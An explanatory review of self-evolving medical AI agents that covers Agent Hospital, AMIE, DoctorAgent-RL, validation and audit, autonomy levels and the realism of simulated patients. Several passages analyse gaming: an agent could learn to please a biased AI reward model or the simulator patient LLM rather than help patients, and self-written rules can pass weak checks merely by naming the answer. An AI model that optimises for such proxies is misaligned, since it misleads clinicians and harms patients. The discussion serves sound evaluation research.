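# Self-evolving AI agents in medicine: can their diagnoses and treatment advice be validated, audited and trusted?

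## What is a self-evolving clinical agent, and what would it take to trust one?

A self-evolving clinical agent is a medical AI system that changes itself as it gains experience with real or simulated patients. It may take a history, order tests, suggest a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and what it learns from one case alters how it handles the next. Most medical software is tested before release and then stays the same until its makers update it. An agent that rewrites parts of itself between patients could keep improving after release, but it could also get worse without anybody noticing.

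Such a system is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and responds to text with text. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, lists among the medical uses of LLMs drafting clinical notes and helping with differential diagnosis (working out which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms). It also warns that LLMs can produce falsehoods and spread bias, and that their answers are hard to explain.

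An LLM on its own answers a prompt and stops. It becomes an agent when a developer places it in a loop, so that it can ask a question, read the reply, look something up, keep notes and choose its next step. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, defines agents fairly strictly. The system must pursue a goal through repeated interaction and adapt its later actions to what it observes, so a long chain of prompts is not enough. Adapting within one consultation is not self-evolution, because a fixed agent can revise its assessment of one patient several times and still approach the next patient exactly as it approached the last. An agent also doesn't need memory, as Ardic (2026) notes in a short review of clinical agents.

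Suppose a doctor agent, meaning an agent that plays the clinician, sees a simulated patient. A second LLM plays the patient from a written case, and the software holds the correct diagnosis. The patient is a 68-year-old woman who has had burning pain around the left side of her chest for three days and has now noticed blisters there. The agent asks about new soaps, diagnoses contact dermatitis and recommends a steroid cream. The correct diagnosis is shingles, a reactivation of the chickenpox virus that becomes more common with age. After the consultation, the software marks the agent's diagnosis wrong, and the agent adds a rule to its notes: "In patients over 60 with blisters, consider shingles first."

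Simulated patients let developers train an agent on whole consultations without using confidential data. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, finds that developers use simulation mainly for training and testing, and rarely for decisions about a particular patient. It also finds that the realism of a simulation limits how far its results apply to real care.

Much of this work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns what to do from a numerical reward. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the woman's condition and everything that has happened in the consultation so far. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as asking where exactly it hurts. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, say 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and learning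 means adjusting the policy to raise the expected total reward. Learning is harder in medicine than in a board game. The agent never observes the disease itself, only symptoms, images and test results. The reward may also come only at the end of a long consultation, so the program has to work out which of twenty questions contributed to it.

### What can change, and in response to what

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey centred on medical imaging, give a compact notation for all this. Version $t$ of an agent is a pair:

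$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the LLM that training sets. $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold around the LLM: the prompt $p_t$ (its standing instructions), the memory $m_t$, the tools $T_t$ and the control logic $g_t$, which is the program that decides what happens in what order. An update rule $U$ produces the next version:

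$$A_{t+1} = U(A_{1:t}, S_t)$$

$S_t$ is the learning signal, and $A_{1:t}$ is the history of every version so far, which lets developers compare a new version with its predecessors and go back if it is worse. In the shingles case, the weights, prompt, tools and control logic stay the same, and $m_{t+1}$ is $m_t$ plus one sentence.

Medical work has also gone furthest on memory, according to Zhu and colleagues. One system they describe, Evo-MedAgent, stores solved cases, rules distilled from those cases, and a record of which tools proved reliable under which conditions. The lesson about shingles could instead go into the prompt, as a standing instruction to ask about the skin whenever a patient reports one-sided pain. The agent could also change its tools by starting to call an image classifier for rashes, adjusting the settings of one it already has, or writing a new one. Or it could change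 its control logic by adding a step that checks every skin diagnosis before the patient hears it. Rewriting control logic is the most radical change to the scaffold, and it has barely begun in medicine.

The agent could also train the lesson into its weights. Zhu and colleagues describe this route as slow, and changes to the scaffold as fast and reversible. Scaffold changes are also easier to oversee, because a dermatologist can read the sentence about blisters, object to it and delete it. Once training has spread the same lesson across billions of numbers, nobody can find it by reading them. Timing also affects oversight. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), which sorts agents outside medicine by a similar list of parts, treats *when* an agent changes as a separate question. A hospital could test a change made overnight before the clinic opens, but would have no chance to test one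 made halfway through a consultation.

Zhu and colleagues sort learning signals into three families. With *self-made examples*, the agent writes its own training material. It might invent fifty consultations about shingles and keep those that pass a quality filter. The filter is essential because a model that trains on its own unfiltered output gradually loses the rare cases. With *self-judgment*, the agent grades its own work. It might reread the transcript against a checklist and find that it never asked where the blisters were, or run the same case ten times and treat agreement between the runs as a sign of quality. Agreement is a weak sign, though, because all ten runs can mistake shingles for dermatitis.

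The remaining family is *experience from an environment*, which includes the missed shingles case. The agent acts, something outside it responds, and the record forms a trajectory of observations, actions and rewards, $(o_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, o_T, a_T, r_T)$. Zhu and colleagues regard this as the richest signal and argue that it suits medicine well because clinical work produces so many automatic checks. The results of those checks arrive at very different speeds. Software can tell at once whether a report contradicts itself or whether a recommended dose falls within a guideline. A laboratory swab of the blister fluid would take longer. The result the woman cares about most, whether she still has nerve pain in the spring, arrives last, and by then other events may have affected it. So an agent that learns quickly will learn mostly from the checks least directly related to the patient's health.

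In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) scored 49 studies of LLM agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. Five fully used reinforcement-based adaptation and three did so in part. One both added new knowledge and deliberately discarded outdated knowledge. None had a full method for detecting drift, the gradual shift in patients or practice that makes old lessons wrong, and about 86% gave a human no way to intervene during a run. The reinforcement count understates self-evolution somewhat because it does not count Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital whose doctor agents learn through memory as they treat simulated patients. Even so, most of the 49 look like fixed agents, and Zhu and colleagues themselves call clinical self-evolution an aspiration, not a solved problem.

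### Validation, audit and trust

People who ask whether such an agent is "safe" are usually asking several things at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

*Validation* means testing whether a stated version of the agent performs well enough for a stated use. The rule about blisters shows why the version has to be stated. The rule fixes the case that prompted it, but it may mislead the agent about an 80-year-old with bullous pemphigoid, an autoimmune disease that blisters the skin of older people and needs different treatment. It also does nothing for a 30-year-old on immune-suppressing drugs who also has shingles. Testing the agent again on the 68-year-old would reveal neither problem. As Zhu and colleagues observe, the system that passed its tests at time $t$ is no longer the one treating patients at $t+1$. One response is to let changes through only in batches. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026)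 describes an agent that sorts its lessons by type, checks each type by its own rules and admits them only to the next "frozen snapshot", a version that does not change while it sees patients. The paper expressly does not claim that these checks establish clinical safety.

*Audit* requires that someone can reconstruct afterwards what the agent did and why it had changed. Suppose that three months later it tells the woman with pemphigoid that she has shingles. An investigator would want to know whether the agent retrieved the blister rule, which simulated consultation produced that rule, which check it passed, and which other patients it affected. *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends that developers version an agent's memory, make each entry traceable to its source, and log every tool call and intermediate output. Yao and Yu (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Clinical Workflows*,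 go further and include audit-ready logs in their definition of an "AI hospital". An agent needs both testing and audit, because a flawless log can still document a terrible decision, and an agent can pass every test while leaving no usable trace.

*Trust* is a question about permission: what may the agent decide, and under whose supervision? Zhu and colleagues distinguish three levels of autonomy.

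- **Level 1, assisted.** The agent answers when a clinician asks, and the clinician confirms every decision. It suggests shingles; the doctor examines the skin.
- **Level 2, cooperative.** The agent breaks the task into steps and carries them out, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. It takes the history, looks up the woman's kidney function and drafts an antiviral prescription for the doctor to sign.
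- **Level 3, fully autonomous.** The agent runs the whole process and calls a human only for exceptions. It prescribes and books the follow-up itself, and summons a doctor if the blisters are near an eye.

They conclude that "no current system fully achieves Level 3". The levels are useful, but *Agentic AI in medicine* better describes autonomy as belonging to a particular task, setting and set of permissions. Calling a system "a Level 2 agent" can wrongly suggest that the level is a fixed property of the model. The same agent might reasonably draft prescriptions for shingles but only offer suggestions about chest pain. Autonomy is also separate from self-evolution, since an agent confined to Level 1 can rewrite its memory every night and a fully autonomous one could go unchanged for years. Zhu and colleagues blur this distinction when they count self-evolving systems as steps towards Level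 3.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about medical agents comes in kinds that differ greatly in strength.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The agent answers written questions with known answers | Whether it can gather the facts for itself |
| Simulated patients | It interviews an LLM that plays a patient | Whether real people talk, and fall ill, like the simulation |
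| Old records | It works from the files of patients whom doctors treated in the past | What would have happened if those doctors had followed its advice |
| Human actors | It consults with people who play patients | Whether it copes with real illness |
| Silent running | It handles live cases, but clinicians cannot see its output | How clinicians and patients would respond to it |
| Supervised use | Clinicians see its advice and accept or reject it | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
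| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Chance decides who gets care with the agent, and researchers compare how patients fare | Whether the result holds in other hospitals and after the next update |

The order is rough in the middle. Old records contain real disease but no conversation, and actors offer the reverse.

Most published work sits near the top of the table, where the evidence is weakest. According to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a 2026 review, Bedi and colleagues examined 519 evaluations of LLMs in healthcare and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Past patient records give stronger evidence, but they show only how patients fared under the treatment they actually received. If the agent would have prescribed something else, researchers have to estimate the result by off-policy evaluation, a set of statistical methods for judging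 one policy from records made under another.

Silent running is the first test on live cases. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect care. In a British chest X-ray study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the AI system read incoming images, radiologists and other clinicians could not see its findings, and the researchers reviewed its output later. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how teams run such trials and what they measure, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, likewise found no settled standard. Doctor agents are harder to test this way than X-ray readers, because much of their skill lies in choosing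 questions. A silent agent cannot ask the patient anything and can only comment on what a human clinician asked.

Once clinicians see the advice, researchers must also study how clinicians respond, including how often they override the agent and how often they follow it when it is wrong. *AI as an intervention*, published in 2025, argues that developers should judge medical AI as they would any other intervention, by what it does to patient outcomes. Few developers have done so. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) traced every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials, and only three trials had a patient-centred main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other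 trials measured surrogates, chiefly diagnostic accuracy. For the shingles agent, the share of correct diagnoses would be a surrogate, and the burden of lasting nerve pain would be an outcome. The team found trials partly through links in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some, but a few more trials would still leave most devices untested on patient outcomes. The devices also differ from a doctor agent that takes histories, since 78% of them belong to radiology.

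A self-evolving agent is also harder to trial because it keeps changing. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out a similar path in six stages, from old data through silent evaluation to a randomised trial and surveillance afterwards. It specifies that the model entering silent evaluation should be "locked", meaning it no longer changes. An agent that kept learning through a year-long trial might begin with one rule about blisters and end with several hundred, and the trial's result would not apply to any single version of it. Its developers could freeze it for the year or use the trial to test the updating procedure itself.

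## How do doctor agents improve by treating simulated patients?

Agent Hospital is the best-known attempt to let doctor agents teach themselves by treating simulated patients. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing released it in May 2024 and had greatly expanded it by January 2025. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Agent Hospital* that the main advantage of simulation is that it saves time and work. A human doctor may need two years to see 10,000 patients, while a doctor agent can treat that many in a few days, and nobody has to label the training cases by hand. The team also wanted to know whether what the agents learn from simulated patients helps them answer questions about real medicine.

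### From falling ill to follow-up

In Agent Hospital, LLMs play everyone, including the patients, nurses and doctors. A patient starts out as a healthy resident, and then the software gives him a disease at random. A triage nurse picks a department for him, and he registers, waits, describes his symptoms to a doctor agent and takes whichever test it orders. The doctor agent names a disease and chooses a treatment, and the patient collects any medicine and goes home. An LLM then predicts whether he recovers. If he gets worse, he comes back the next day.

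To create this patient, the software first picks a disease and a severity. It then gives an LLM a description of the disease and has it write a complete medical record with symptoms, test results, the correct diagnosis and a suitable treatment. Doctor agents cannot see the record, so they have to ask questions and order tests. Because the software chooses the disease first, every patient comes with a correct diagnosis and the team needs no hand-labelled data. In the first version, people checked that the generated cases made medical sense. The later version adds a quality-control agent to screen them. Such an agent can catch a record that contradicts itself, but it will struggle to notice something that the disease description leaves out.

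For each patient in the first version, the doctor agent makes three multiple-choice decisions. It picks one of 16 tests, one of eight diseases, and a treatment plan for mild, moderate or severe illness. A wrong diagnosis automatically makes the treatment wrong.

The agent learns by a method called MedAgent-Zero, which changes only the memory $m_t$ and not the LLM's weights. When the agent gets a decision right, it stores the case and its reasoning in a *medical record library*. When it gets one wrong, it compares its answer with the correct one and writes a general rule that would have prevented the mistake. It then tries the same case again with the rule in its prompt. If it succeeds, the rule enters the *experience base*. If it fails again, the software discards the rule.

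To find useful entries for a new patient, the software converts texts into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. It ranks stored entries by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

where $q$ is the vector for the new patient and $e$ the vector for a stored entry. In the simulated hospital, the three closest cases and the three closest rules are candidates for the agent's prompt, and an LLM first removes any rules that look unhelpful.

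Li and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has had throat discomfort, a dry mouth and a dry cough for two weeks. Without the stored rules or past cases, the agent chooses the wrong test, diagnosis and treatment. With only the rules, it gets just the treatment wrong, and with only the past cases, it gets just the test wrong. With both, it orders a blood test, diagnoses chronic bronchitis and recommends mild treatment, all of which match the record.

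The record itself is dubious, though. Doctors usually define chronic bronchitis as a cough that brings up phlegm for at least three months a year, two years running. Two weeks of dry cough cannot meet that definition, and a cold, or the cough that lingers after one, is much more likely. The method worked as designed but taught the agent something false, because one rule in the agent's prompt, written after an earlier failure, was that the common cold had been the wrong answer and chronic bronchitis fitted better.

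The retest is a weak check because the agent sees the correct answer when it writes each rule, so a rule can pass just by naming that answer. As with the shingles rule, a pass shows only that the rule fixes the case that prompted it.

### What the evolved agents scored

The team's two versions differ so much that their results need keeping apart.

| | First version (May 2024) | Later version (January 2025) |
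|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 8, all respiratory | 339, in a hospital with 32 departments |
| Source for generating patients | An infectious-disease textbook | Disease descriptions from one encyclopaedia |
| Training patients | 10,000 | 20,000 per department and task |
| Test patients | 500 | 200 per department and task |
| Exam test | 72 respiratory questions | Questions from all departments |
| Best exam score | 93.06% with GPT-4 | 92.22% with GPT-4o |
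| Same LLM without the method | 86.11% | 88.22% |

In the first version's simulated hospital, the doctor agent ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Before training, its accuracy on the test patients was below 40% for every task. Its highest accuracy was 88% for choosing a medical test, 95.6% for diagnosis and 77.6% for treatment. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then unevenly, fluctuating most for the choice of medical test.

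The later version reports some larger gains, including a rise from 9% to 82% in GPT-3.5's accuracy on rheumatic heart disease, damage to the heart valves that follows rheumatic fever. That figure probably rests on very few patients. Only 21 of the 32 departments treat patients, so a typical department has about 16 diseases and 200 test patients, or roughly a dozen patients per disease. The two percentages match one and nine correct answers out of eleven. The team also ran the respiratory department through 50,000 patients to trace a longer learning curve, but every point on that curve is still a score against generated records.

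Li and colleagues used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, to test whether the agent's skills transfer to what they call the real world. On the 72 questions used in the paper's first version, GPT-4 alone got 62 right and the evolved agent got 67. The best rival method, in which several LLMs confer, got 66. A one-question lead is weak evidence that the evolved agent is better than that method.

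Much of the improvement over plain GPT-4 also came from sources other than treating patients. For the exam, the team filled the record library with questions that an LLM had generated from medical news and the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference. Only the rules came from simulated patients. GPT-4 answered 66 questions correctly with the library alone, 65 with the rules alone, and 67 with both.

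Adding more simulated patients did not reliably help either. With the library in place, GPT-4 answered 66 questions correctly using rules from 2,000 patients, 64 with rules from 4,000, 65 from 6,000 and 67 from 8,000. The team chose 8,000 because that score beat every rival. Choosing the number of patients by exam score makes the method look better than it is, since anyone using it on real patients would have to choose the number in advance.

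The later exam result is more reliable. MedQA's full test set has 1,273 questions, so the gain from 88.22% to 92.22% is about 51 questions. Medprompt, a prompting method that shows the model similar solved questions, reached 91.52%, about nine questions behind the evolved agent, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The team also chose the hospital's 32 departments by sorting MedQA's test questions, which is far from training on the answers but does mean they designed the hospital to match the test.

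Like any written exam, MedQA does not assess how well the agent questions patients or orders tests. More generally, the survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) states that "success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity."

*OpenHospital* (2026), a newer simulated hospital, produced smaller gains. Its doctor agents went through 22 batches of training patients and reflected on their work as they went. They mainly learned to order fewer pointless tests, with the precision of their test orders rising from 45.05% to 61.31%. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34%, but agreement with the reference treatment plans rose only from 58.49% to 61.52%.

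### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The name MedAgent-Zero echoes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Li and colleagues draw the comparison themselves, noting that neither system uses hand-labelled examples. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself and became stronger than any earlier Go program. A machine might be able to master medicine in a similar way.

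AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator and an exact reward, and no doctor agent has either. A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, and the rules settle who has won. A simulated patient follows whatever an LLM wrote after reading a description of a disease. If the description of heart attacks doesn't mention that people with diabetes sometimes have them without chest pain, an agent could treat 50,000 patients generated from it and never see such a case. The agent is also rewarded for agreeing with the generated record, which can be wrong, as it was in the two-week case of chronic bronchitis.

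AlphaGo Zero also found moves that no human had taught it, whereas a doctor agent marked against generated records can at best learn to agree with the model that wrote them. Practice could still help, because an LLM can contain a fact and fail to use it when a case calls for it. The 51 extra exam questions suggest that something useful carries over. The team acknowledges that GPT-3.5 alone ran the simulator's first version and that generated records may differ from real ones.

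### AMIE's practice conversations

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) also learns from simulated patients, but it does so by changing its weights. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* that a good medical conversation is harder to score than a game of Go. They therefore start from a known disease, as Agent Hospital does, and treat a correct diagnosis as a win.

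AMIE's training has an inner loop, which improves conversations, and an outer loop, which improves the model.

1. **Case writing.** The software retrieves 60 web passages about a disease, covering who gets it, its symptoms and how doctors manage it. After another LLM removes irrelevant passages, AMIE writes a patient who fits the rest.
2. **Conversation.** AMIE plays the doctor, the patient and a moderator who decides when the conversation has finished.
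3. **Criticism.** AMIE also plays a critic who knows the true diagnosis and tells the doctor what to improve. The doctor starts again with the same patient, still holding the earlier transcript. This happens twice.
4. **Retraining.** The software discards conversations in which the doctor missed the diagnosis and trains AMIE on the rest. The new version can then return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 3 produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions in each round. Since AMIE creates and plays the patient and also judges the doctor, a consistent error in the model could pass through all four steps. The web passages and about 89,000 transcripts of real American consultations in the training data help to anchor the process. The first round of training used no simulated conversations.

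AMIE then consulted with human actors playing patients, which provides stronger evidence than anything from Agent Hospital. The trial tested a fixed version of AMIE, the product of self-improvement, and not an agent that was still changing. Twenty trained actors in Canada and India played 159 patients. Each patient had one text-chat consultation with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order, and the actors did not know which was which. Three specialists rated each pair of consultations.

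AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one more often than the physicians' list did, whether the specialists counted only the top entry or all ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including several about empathy.

When Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from the physicians' transcripts instead of its own, its accuracy barely changed. AMIE was apparently about as good as the physicians at drawing out information and better at interpreting it. This is slightly surprising, given how many conversations AMIE had practised. The trial cannot show how much the practice contributed, because it compared AMIE with physicians and not with a version of AMIE trained without self-play. The direct evidence for the inner loop is more modest. An automated judge rated the simulated conversations higher on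 four criteria after the critic's feedback than before.

The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by live text chat, and AMIE's longer, tidier replies may have seemed more caring. The mix of cases was also unusual, with only ten of the 159 centred on patients with no worrying new diagnosis, whereas much of primary care is ruling disease out. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient had low English literacy.

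### From diagnosis to treatment

A newer version of AMIE plans treatment over several visits. One agent talks to the patient while another searches clinical guidelines, reads about six at a time, drafts four plans and merges them into one with citations. The system carries a summary of each patient from visit to visit, but it too is fixed.

Google's team tested AMIE against 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases of three visits each, again with actors and text chat. *Nature* published the study in June 2026, but the detailed results come from the earlier preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025). Specialists judged 88% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 74% of the physicians', although the difference was no longer significant at the later visits. AMIE's clearest lead was in precision, which meant naming a drug,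 dose and duration rather than just "an antibiotic". The specialists found its treatments precise enough in 94% of first visits, compared with 67% for the physicians, and it stayed at least 20 percentage points ahead at the later visits. The physicians were slightly better at avoiding unnecessary tests at follow-up, but the difference could be due to chance.

AMIE's treatments also followed guidelines more often than the physicians' did at every visit, with 89% against 75% at the first. However, the reference plans came from British guidelines, while the physicians practised in Canada and India. Both could search the same 627 documents, but AMIE could take in hundreds of pages in about a minute. The short gap between visits, a day or two instead of weeks, helped the physicians by giving them less time to forget.

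The team also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. With drug references available, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder ones correctly and the physicians 47.8%. Palepu and colleagues say their findings do not suggest AMIE is ready for clinical care, and they call for feasibility studies with real patients. Google has since begun such studies, as *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes.

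### Does the newer AMIE still learn by self-play?

The doctor agent in the *Nature* paper *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) learns mostly from scripted conversations rather than by treating simulated patients. According to the paper's supplement, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, invents a patient and outlines up to three visits. It then writes each whole conversation in a single pass, including both the doctor's and the patient's lines, and criticises and revises its draft. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is trained on the result. The training data still include the older self-play conversations, but Gemini has rewritten them.

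Writing a conversation in one pass takes far fewer calls to the model, and the team cites this efficiency as a benefit. In the original loop, the doctor agent had to work out the disease by asking questions. Here, the model writing the conversation is given the disease at the start and told to portray a doctor who doesn't know it, so the learner may see questions that are suspiciously well aimed. The method seems closer to a stronger model writing training material for a weaker one than to self-play.

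The next stage is reinforcement learning. The team collected pairs of answers, each with a judgement about which was better, and trained a *reward model* to predict those judgements. The smaller model then wrote replies to prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. Clinical experts supplied 2,043 of the judgements, and another AI, Gemini, supplied the other 2,440, slightly over half.

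The supplement gives a reason to be wary of that. While choosing a design for the planning agent, the team asked Gemini to compare AI-written treatment plans with human experts' reference plans. Gemini preferred the AI's plans between 75% and 95% of the time, which the team attributes to a known bias of LLM judges towards machine-written text. The team could still use the scores to compare AI designs, but if the scores were used as a reward, the same bias would push an agent towards sounding like Gemini, whether or not that helped a patient.

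### Learning from the whole consultation

AMIE's reinforcement learning mostly trains the agent on one reply at a time. The prompt is a conversation up to the patient's latest message, and the agent is scored on its next reply. Because the exercise ends there, the score doesn't penalise an early question for sending the rest of the consultation in the wrong direction.

DoctorAgent-RL, which Feng and colleagues described in 2025, trains on entire consultations instead. An LLM plays the patient from a written case. At each turn, the doctor agent decides whether to ask another question or commit to a diagnosis, and an evaluator scores the consultation. The reward depends on whether the diagnosis was right, how efficiently the questions drew out useful information, and whether the agent followed the consultation's rules. Feng and colleagues found that the trained agent outperformed existing models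 at multi-turn questioning and at the final diagnosis.

This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned than a store of written rules is, because the agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier moves. It also makes the agent more dependent on the LLM that plays the patient, since the agent is rewarded for questions that work on that LLM and will get better at asking them. If the simulated patient answers every question truthfully and to the point, as AMIE's were told to, brisk questioning will score well. The agent will then get no practice with patients who are frightened of the answer, or who say they have "a couple" of drinks a night when they have six.

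## How well do simulated patients stand in for real ones?

A simulated patient can be realistic in one way and unrealistic in another. It should report what its case file says, but it should also talk like someone who is ill, forgetting or leaving things out and sometimes being wrong. A set of simulated patients should vary as much as real patients do. If the doctor agent prescribes something, the simulated patient should get better or worse as a real person would. Each of these needs its own test, and researchers have tested whether simulated patients stick to their case files far more thoroughly than whether they respond realistically to treatment.

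### Agreement with the case file

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used real hospital records to build 170 simulated patients, each with one of five conditions that bring people to an emergency department, such as pneumonia or a stroke. One LLM plays the patient, and a second checks the patient's accuracy. The second LLM picks out the sentences that carry information, finds the relevant entries in the patient's file, and labels each sentence as supported or contradicted by the file. When Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, played the patients, about 98% of the sentences that the second LLM could check agreed with the file.

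No file covers everything a doctor might ask, though, so the team lets the model improvise missing details. Nearly two in five statements contained some detail that wasn't in the file. Four clinicians rated the improvised details 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility, but plausible details can still mislead. Invented night sweats, for example, fit pneumonia but could also lead a doctor to suspect tuberculosis.

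*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Its software splits each reply into medical claims, looks them up in a database of medical terms linked to the patient's record, and makes the simulated patient answer again if a claim has no support. A patient with high blood pressure may mention "my blood pressure pill", but not a diabetes pill if the record contains no diabetes. Without any check, the simulator invented symptoms in 24.2% of responses. An LLM checking without the database reduced this to 17.8%, and the full system reduced it to 6.7%. Ratings of realism fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5.

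### Behaving like a person

The two most common problems with simulated patients are *oversharing*, or telling the doctor too much, and too little variety, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026).

*LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses oversharing with EvoPatient, a system in which patient and doctor agents evolve together without retraining the LLM. Doctor agents question a patient agent about real medical records, and the software stores the exchanges that pass a quality check. The patient agent later retrieves similar exchanges as examples for its own answers, and the doctor agents retrieve sequences of good questions.

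To test EvoPatient, the team included "cheat questions" such as "Please tell me your medical condition", which often lead an ordinary patient agent to recite its record. EvoPatient scored 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 for withholding such information, compared with 0.82 for an LLM given two example answers to copy. Raters with clinical training compared the two systems' answers to these questions and preferred EvoPatient's 51% of the time and the other LLM's 10% of the time. On ordinary questions, they called 64% of the comparisons a draw.

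Another of EvoPatient's measures, relevance, depends on how similar an answer is to the question, so a patient who rambles about her grandson scores lower. That makes sense for replacing *standardised patients*, the actors whom medical schools train to play a case consistently for every student, but less sense for testing a doctor agent that must cope with any patient. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients can behave like "answering machines".

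PatientSim varies simulated patients' behaviour by combining six personalities, including impatient, overanxious and distrustful, with three levels of language ability and good or poor recall. Adding one highly confused patient makes 37 personas. Four general practitioners each chatted with 27 of these patients, for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, and rated them 3.89 out of 4 on average.

Despite that high score, *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that PatientSim's answers often contained enough detail to make the diagnosis. The study made the patients vaguer about where a symptom was, what it felt like and when it began, and clinicians found them more realistic. The original raters knew which persona each patient was meant to have and judged how well the patient fitted it, which is much easier than judging whether a patient could pass for a real one. Kyung and colleagues also found that most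 LLMs played impatient and distrustful patients badly, possibly because safety training discourages them from being unpleasant.

The obvious way to judge simulated patients would be to compare them with recordings of real consultations, but privacy rules make those hard to get. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses conversations with human actors instead, and acknowledges that this standard is imperfect.

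### Covering the population

Each simulated patient may be believable while the whole group is far too uniform. *The Average Patient* (2026) shows this with questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two people can both score 15 while one sleeps badly and has lost interest in everything, and the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. The researchers therefore compared patients who had the same total, using

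$$D(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{9} |X_k - X'_k| \;\middle|\; T = t\right]$$

where $X_k$ and $X'_k$ are two patients' scores for symptom $k$, and $T$ is the total they share. $D(t)$ is the number of points by which two such patients differ on average, summed over the nine symptoms.

At total questionnaire scores from 15 to 24, two real people's answers differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as those of two patients played by the same LLM. Patients played by all 17 LLMs reported nearly every symptom to some degree, answering "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people with the same totals. On a trauma questionnaire, even students told to fake an injury for money resembled genuine patients more closely than any LLM did.

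The simulated patients vary too little partly because an instruction that names one of four severities carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, and an LLM tends to give much the same answers each time it gets the same instruction. When the researchers gave the LLM a real person's symptom profile to put into words, they recovered half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Testing an agent on patients who have every symptom cannot show whether it would detect that one is absent. An assessment agent put only a quarter of the patients generated from a severity label alone in the right severity band, compared with about half of those based on real profiles.

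*SynthAgent* (Aghaee, Asgarian and Jeon, 2026) also starts from real data, using national health surveys, insurance claims and published case reports to simulate people with obesity, many of whom also have a mental illness. One agent outlines the patient, and others write the full profile, enrich it, look for contradictions and correct them. The researchers gave the same 30 outlines to four LLMs and had GPT-4o score the resulting 120 profiles. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both averaged about 76 out of 100, and Claude's patients were the most varied.

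However, the team measured variety by how much the patients differed from one another, without checking whether real patients vary in the same ways. The outlines also draw on little data, since the software matches each patient to one of ten survey respondents and three of twenty insurance histories. No clinician rated the profiles, and the team lists the lack of outside clinical validation as a limitation. LLM judges are now normal in this field, according to *PatientHub* (2026), despite their known bias towards machine-written text.

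### Responding to treatment

PatientSim deliberately covers only a single emergency visit, before any treatment. Kyung and colleagues explain that a doctor agent may choose a treatment the real patient never had, and that its effect would depend on her other illnesses, her habits and whether she took the medicine. They judged that simulating this with current methods could lead to misleading or unsafe conclusions.

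Better records would not solve this. Let $Y(a)$ be how a patient would fare under treatment $a$. If she took antibiotic A, even a perfect record of her life contains $Y(A)$ but not $Y(B)$. Researchers can therefore use a case file to check whether a simulated patient described her cough correctly, but not whether she should have recovered on antibiotic B.

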